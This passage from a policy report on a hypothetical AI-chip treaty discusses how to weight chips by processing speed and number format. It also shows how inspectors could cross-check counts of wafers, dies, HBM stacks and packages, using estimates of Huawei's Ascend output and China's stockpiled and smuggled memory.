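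The number format matters even more, and each side has an interest in which one is used. IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if analysts counted Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much at 4-bit speed. American negotiators would want the 8-bit measure, because their chips would use up less of a quota. In December 2025, IFP thought this measure was also more realistic, since most training probably didn't use 4-bit arithmetic yet. But chips made under an 8-bit quota would still have 4-bit circuits, which developers could use for training once they learned how.

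### Who would update the weights

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change a chemical's ozone weight by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party six months after they receive notice of it. This procedure suits chemicals, whose properties stay the same, but Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year. By the time the parties to a chip agreement had met, voted and waited six months, factories could have made millions of the new chips.

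It would be faster to put the formula in the treaty and let a technical body set the weights. A designer would declare the peak speed of each new chip before production, and the body would test samples and publish a weight. The parties would vote only on changes to the formula, such as adding a new number format. Until the body had tested a chip, it could assign a high weight based on the area and transistor density of the chip's logic, which would give the designer a reason to cooperate.

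Changes to how chips are weighted should apply only to chips made afterwards. If the parties switched from 8-bit speed to TPP, the B300's weight would rise from 40,000 to 60,000. Applying the new weight to past production would put a country that had filled its quota with B300s 50% over the limit, even though it had made no extra chips.

### What peak speed leaves out

TPP doesn't measure factors such as memory bandwidth, networking and software, which don't all favour the same country. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's in 2026, but it expects Nvidia to have a 2.9-fold lead in 2028.

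Networking is harder to reduce to a number. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, for a total of 4.6 million TPP. Nvidia links 72 B300s in one rack, for a total of 4.3 million. The systems have almost the same TPP, but Huawei's has more than twice the memory and Nvidia's has over twice the bandwidth between any two chips. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, each with a link that Epoch AI puts at about 1 TB/s in each direction. A chip can send data into the shared network at that rate, but the data may reach a distant chip at a much lower rate.

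Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature, so China might argue that its chips should get a lower weight. But better software can quickly speed up chips that are already installed, so chips given a lower weight one year could deliver several times as much computing power the next.

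Weights based on real performance would also be easier to dispute. Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. When IFP adjusted for price and for the choice of test, it found near parity on many tasks and at most a fivefold advantage. If estimates for a single company's products differ this much, two rival governments are unlikely to agree on a benchmark, but they can agree on peak speed because it follows from the hardware.

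But a cap based only on TPP would encourage designers to improve whatever it leaves out. Replacing an H100 with an H200 would use no more of the quota, and neither would adding faster links between chips. Over several years, such changes could add a lot of inference capacity while total TPP stayed under the cap. The simplest remedy is to set separate limits on memory bandwidth and link speed for each chip, as US export rules already do for bandwidth, and keep TPP as the unit for the total. A single combined score would require the parties to agree on how much bandwidth is worth one unit of processing speed, and the right answer is different for training and inference.

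## Checking one count against another: the case of Huawei's AI chips

Every finished package contains a known number of dies and memory stacks, so inspectors who count at two or more steps can check each count against the others. Huawei is a hard test of this method. Much of its silicon and memory came from abroad, some of it in violation of export controls. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, and half of its 2026 chips probably contain no HBM.

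### The balance at each step

For each type of part at each site, inspectors would calculate:

residual = opening stock + parts received or made − parts in finished products − parts scrapped − closing stock

Suppose a packaging plant starts a quarter with 1 million HBM stacks and receives 8 million more. It finishes 900,000 packages with eight stacks each, using 7.2 million stacks, and scraps another 100,000 packages containing 800,000 stacks. It should have 1 million stacks left. If inspectors find only 900,000, the missing 100,000 are enough for 12,500 packages.

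A single residual of that size proves little, because a late delivery or a clerical error could explain it. A discrepancy from a late delivery reverses in the next quarter, when the parts arrive. If the running total of residuals keeps growing, either parts are leaving the plant or one of the estimates in the balance is wrong.

Comparing the residuals for different parts helps to tell these apart. When a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too, so a wrong packaging yield would produce residuals in both, in the ratio that one package needs. Missing stacks without missing dies suggest a problem with the memory alone. But if a plant records working packages as scrap, the balance has no residual, so inspectors have to check the scrap too.

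The lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip is longer in China than at TSMC. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites JP Morgan analysts who think an Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 flagship, takes about eight months to make with dies from SMIC, with six months for the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to grow by nearly 90% in 2026. At that rate, SMIC would start enough wafers each month for about 50% more chips than Huawei finishes that month. An inspector who compared the two counts directly would wrongly conclude that a third of the silicon was missing.

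### Why unsold chips matter

The roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025 contain about 700,000 logic dies and 4.2 million HBM stacks. An inspector who compared the factories' output with Nvidia's sales and ignored this stock would have thought all of those parts were missing. The memory made up 4% of the year's world supply and was worth about $1.5 billion at $15 per gigabyte. The chips provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output that year.

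The balance also depends on when Nvidia made the chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest over the other three quarters. It reasons that Nvidia rarely holds chips for long and was already switching production to Blackwell. If this assumption is wrong, the quarterly balances would be wrong but not the annual one. Inspectors wouldn't have to guess, because HBM stacks that follow the industry standard carry their week of manufacture.

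Published accounts can be misleading for the same reason. The Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon reported making 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. Its reported growth rates imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI attributes the extra 14,000 sales in 2024 to small chips for use outside data centres. But both totals cover all of Cambricon's products, so the company may have sold chips it made earlier. Its stock of unsold chips at the start of 2024 would show which explanation is right.

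### A real residual in the memory market

Epoch AI found that about 36% of the $7.5 billion HBM market in the last quarter of 2024, or $2.65 billion, went somewhere other than the four big US chip designers.

Much of it probably went to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the US controls on HBM took full effect. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16 GB stacks, the kind used in Huawei's older Ascend 910B, and prices them at $12 to $15 per gigabyte.

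| | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World HBM supply | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Not used by the four US designers | $2.65 billion (36%) | $0.94 billion (15%) |
| Samsung's December shipments to China | $1.3–1.7 billion | — |
| Still unexplained | $1.0–1.3 billion (13–17%) | $0.94 billion (15%) |

Without the December shipments, the two quarters look much the same. The remaining 15% or so would include suppliers' stocks, errors in the model, and memory for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

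The unexplained supply rose from roughly $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $2.65 billion in the fourth, largely because the whole market was growing. Epoch AI puts the four designers' share at 64% to 68% throughout 2024, so about a third of the supply was already unexplained before December. The fall in the unexplained share to 15% after the controls took effect is stronger evidence than the rise in late 2024.

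Earlier Chinese purchases may explain part of the residual from the rest of the year. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. At Epoch AI's prices, 13 million stacks would be worth $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion, about half of the $6.1 billion that the four designers do not account for in 2024. The remainder is close to the $3.5 billion residual for 2025.

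Small errors in the totals have a large effect on the residual, because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. If Epoch AI's supply figure for the last quarter of 2024 were 10% too high, the true residual would be $1.9 billion, and if it were 10% too low, $3.4 billion. The residual also depends on whether unsold chips are counted. By Epoch AI's timing, nearly half of the H20s that Nvidia later wrote off took their memory from that quarter's supply. Each H20 has 96 GB of memory, so leaving those chips out would have added more than $400 million to the residual.

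Epoch AI also tested the model by varying its assumptions thousands of times. In about 5% of the results for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a standard error of about $2.1 billion for the year, which is 6% of supply, or the value of nearly 9 million of the older 16 GB stacks. The December shipments stood out because they made up about a fifth of one quarter's supply. Spread over 2025, the same 7 million stacks would have been 4% to 5% of the total, too little for this method to detect.

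### The dies and memory that reached Huawei

Huawei obtained its about 2.9 million TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues call a "die bank", through another company. A balance for that company could have exposed the arrangement, because the company would have had to show inspectors either finished chips or a stock of dies.

Two other pieces of evidence support the 2.9 million figure. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024. Making 2.9 million dies at a 70% yield would take 55,000 wafers, which implies a price of about $9,000 each. That is plausible for an older process, since TSMC's 5 nm wafers cost at least $16,000. Analysts who took apart a 910C also found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

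Each 910C uses two dies and eight HBM stacks, and each 910B uses one die and four stacks. If every part had gone into a 910C and no packages had failed, the TSMC dies would have been enough for 1.45 million chips, and the 13 million stacks would have been enough for about 1.6 million.

Huawei didn't get all the memory, and some packages failed. The table shows how Epoch AI estimated the amount of memory left for 2026.

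| China's HBM stockpile | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought before the export controls | 13.0 million |
| Share of other Chinese companies (20%) | −2.6 million |
| In Huawei's finished chips, late 2024 and 2025 | −6.1 million |
| Lost in failed packages (20%) | −1.5 million |
| Left at the end of 2025 | 2.8 million |
| Saved by using memory smuggled in 2025 | +1.5 million |
| Available for 2026 | 4.3 million |

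At the same 80% packaging yield, 4.3 million stacks are enough for 430,000 more 910Cs. Without the smuggled memory, the number would be 280,000.

That 280,000 depends heavily on two assumptions. It would fall to 150,000 if the packaging yield were 70% and rise to 410,000 if the yield were 90%. Changing Huawei's share of the stockpile from 80% to 70% or 90% has the same effect.

Cambricon's sales provide a rough check on the share. The company sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 2025, each with 80 GB of HBM. With packaging losses, these chips would have used the equivalent of 850,000 of the 16 GB stacks, a third of the 2.6 million that Epoch AI sets aside for Huawei's competitors. Other Chinese designers may have used the rest, but if Huawei got those stacks, it could have made another 175,000 chips.

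The date of the opening stock matters even more. Epoch AI says Huawei built up the 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024, so it subtracts only the chips made since then, but Patel and colleagues date only 7 million of them. If the total includes memory Huawei had already used earlier in 2024, almost none would have been left. Their shipment figures for both years imply that Huawei used about 10 million of its 10.4 million stacks, including losses, which would leave enough for fewer than 40,000 910Cs. This may be why they expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025.

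The same calculation for dies gives a very different result. Patel and colleagues' shipment figures imply that Huawei used about 2.5 million dies over the two years, again assuming that 20% of packages failed. That is fewer than it received from TSMC alone. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million more dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. Huawei should therefore have had around 2.9 million unused dies at the end of 2025.

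If those dies exist and Huawei can find enough HBM, it could turn them into nearly 1.2 million 910Cs, with more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. But the dies may not exist. Elsewhere in the same report, Patel and colleagues say that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025, only 370,000 more than they expected it to ship. That suggests a much smaller surplus, though inspectors would need to visit the warehouse to find out how many dies are there.

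### How many chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI collected estimates from analysts, newspapers and the US government. Most agree fairly well for 2024, but they diverge for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | — |
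| Bloomberg | — | 300,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | — | 200,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure might cover only chips made entirely in China, as Epoch AI suggests. If it is meant as a total, it is hard to reconcile with the stockpiles. Even if all 200,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have used only 400,000 dies and 1.6 million stacks, not counting packaging losses. Huawei had little reason to leave millions of dies and stacks in storage while Chinese companies were short of AI chips.

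The figures for the dies, the memory and the 805,000 chips all come from SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI relied partly on SemiAnalysis for its own total. The agreement among these figures is therefore weaker evidence for the higher estimates than it would be if separate inspectors had counted each step.

The number of installed systems provides a more independent check. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each is a CloudMatrix system with 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This is consistent with the higher estimates but doesn't rule out the lowest one, because Huawei could have made 50,000 910Cs in 2024, 200,000 in 2025 and another 134,000 by September 2026.

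Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output of computing power at 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, 530,000 in 2025 (range 450,000 to 620,000) and 880,000 in 2026. The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but computing power grows by only two-thirds because most of the new chips are Ascend 950s, which are slower than the 910C.

### Why the forecast for 2026 was too low

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign memory. They based this on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest input. They expected China's stockpile to be gone and CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 chips with eight stacks each.

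Huawei's plans were more ambitious. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported a target of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole range. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave the same 910C figure and called the report unconfirmed. At an 80% packaging yield, 600,000 910Cs would need 6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, more than the 4.3 million that Epoch AI thinks were available.

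Epoch AI later estimated a total of 1.5 million chips, which matches the number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship.

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | In the 2025 forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | No |
| Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | No |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Yes, as 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
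| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

The forecast looks accurate for the number of chips with Chinese HBM, but only because two differences cancel out. Epoch AI expects about half as many Chinese stacks as Patel and colleagues did, and each 950DT uses half as many stacks as a 910C. Measured in computing power, their forecast for these chips was about twice Epoch AI's estimate.

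The biggest difference is the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of the work where slow memory matters least. An analyst who forecasts output from the scarcest part has to assume that the design will keep needing it, but a designer facing a shortage or a quota has a strong reason to design around that part.

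Epoch AI's figures are also uncertain, especially for Chinese HBM. It treats SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity as year-end levels, and assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions reduce its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million to 240,000.

The true number could also be lower. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production. In November, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM and could not replace it, its output would fall to 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100-equivalents.

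The figure for smuggled memory is weaker still, and Epoch AI describes it as highly speculative. Epoch AI derives it from unusual increases in two distributors' revenue, which it converts into memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. If the distributors instead received the roughly $4,000 a unit that Stan's broker reported, the same revenue would represent enough stacks for only about 7,000 chips, rather than 80,000.

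Chip prices suggest that Huawei is short of HBM. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the price of a 950DT card rose by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed around $20,000. Such a steep rise makes a large hidden supply of HBM less likely, although strong demand could also have contributed.

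### What each count would have caught

The table applies each count to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. It ignores time lags and assumes that inspectors could visit every plant involved.

| Count | Chips included | H100-equivalents included |
|---|---|---|
| New wafers at 5 nm and below | None | None |
| New wafers at 7 nm and below | 1.07–1.5 million, mixed with other products | 540,000–880,000 |
| New dies of registered AI designs | 1.07–1.5 million | 540,000–880,000 |
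| New HBM stacks made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| All HBM stacks entering packaging plants | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| Finished packages | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Even a complete count of the HBM entering packaging plants would miss half of the chips and 43% of the computing power, because the 950PR probably has no HBM. A count of only new Chinese HBM would miss 86% of the computing power.

The ranges for wafers and dies reflect uncertainty about the 910Cs. If Huawei made them with leftover TSMC dies, a count of silicon made in 2026 would include only the 950s. The TSMC dies would have appeared in the count for 2024, under another customer's name.

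Huawei's chips would also be hard to pick out from a wafer count. If about 50 good Ascend 950 dies come from each wafer and 80% of packages work, making the 1.07 million 950s takes around 54,000 wafers. That is 7% of the 720,000 wafers SMIC could process in a year at 60,000 a month. Outside estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by 360,000 wafers a year, nearly seven times the number used for the 950s.

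A package count would include every chip, whatever its memory and wherever its dies came from, but it would have given no warning of the stockpiles. In December 2024, Huawei's package count would have looked normal while 7 million HBM stacks were on their way to China. A record of HBM shipments would have revealed those stacks within weeks, and Huawei was still turning some of that memory into chips in 2026.

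All the figures for Huawei are outside estimates, but its packaging plants must already have many of the uncertain numbers. Inspectors could read the packaging yield from test records instead of assuming 80%. They could use manufacturing dates on the memory stacks to help establish when China acquired the stockpile, and die identifiers to tell TSMC's dies from SMIC's. They could also match each supplier's shipments to its customers' receipts, so a company that bought AI parts and passed them on would have to account for them.

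Tracking stacks by serial number could make the remaining error very small. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's packaging plants would handle about 5.9 million HBM stacks in 2026, including those lost in failed packages. If inspectors lost track of one stack in a thousand, the missing stacks would be enough for about 590 of Huawei's 910C chips. By comparison, a ten-percentage-point error in the assumed packaging yield changes the estimate of how many chips Huawei could make from its old stockpile by 130,000.
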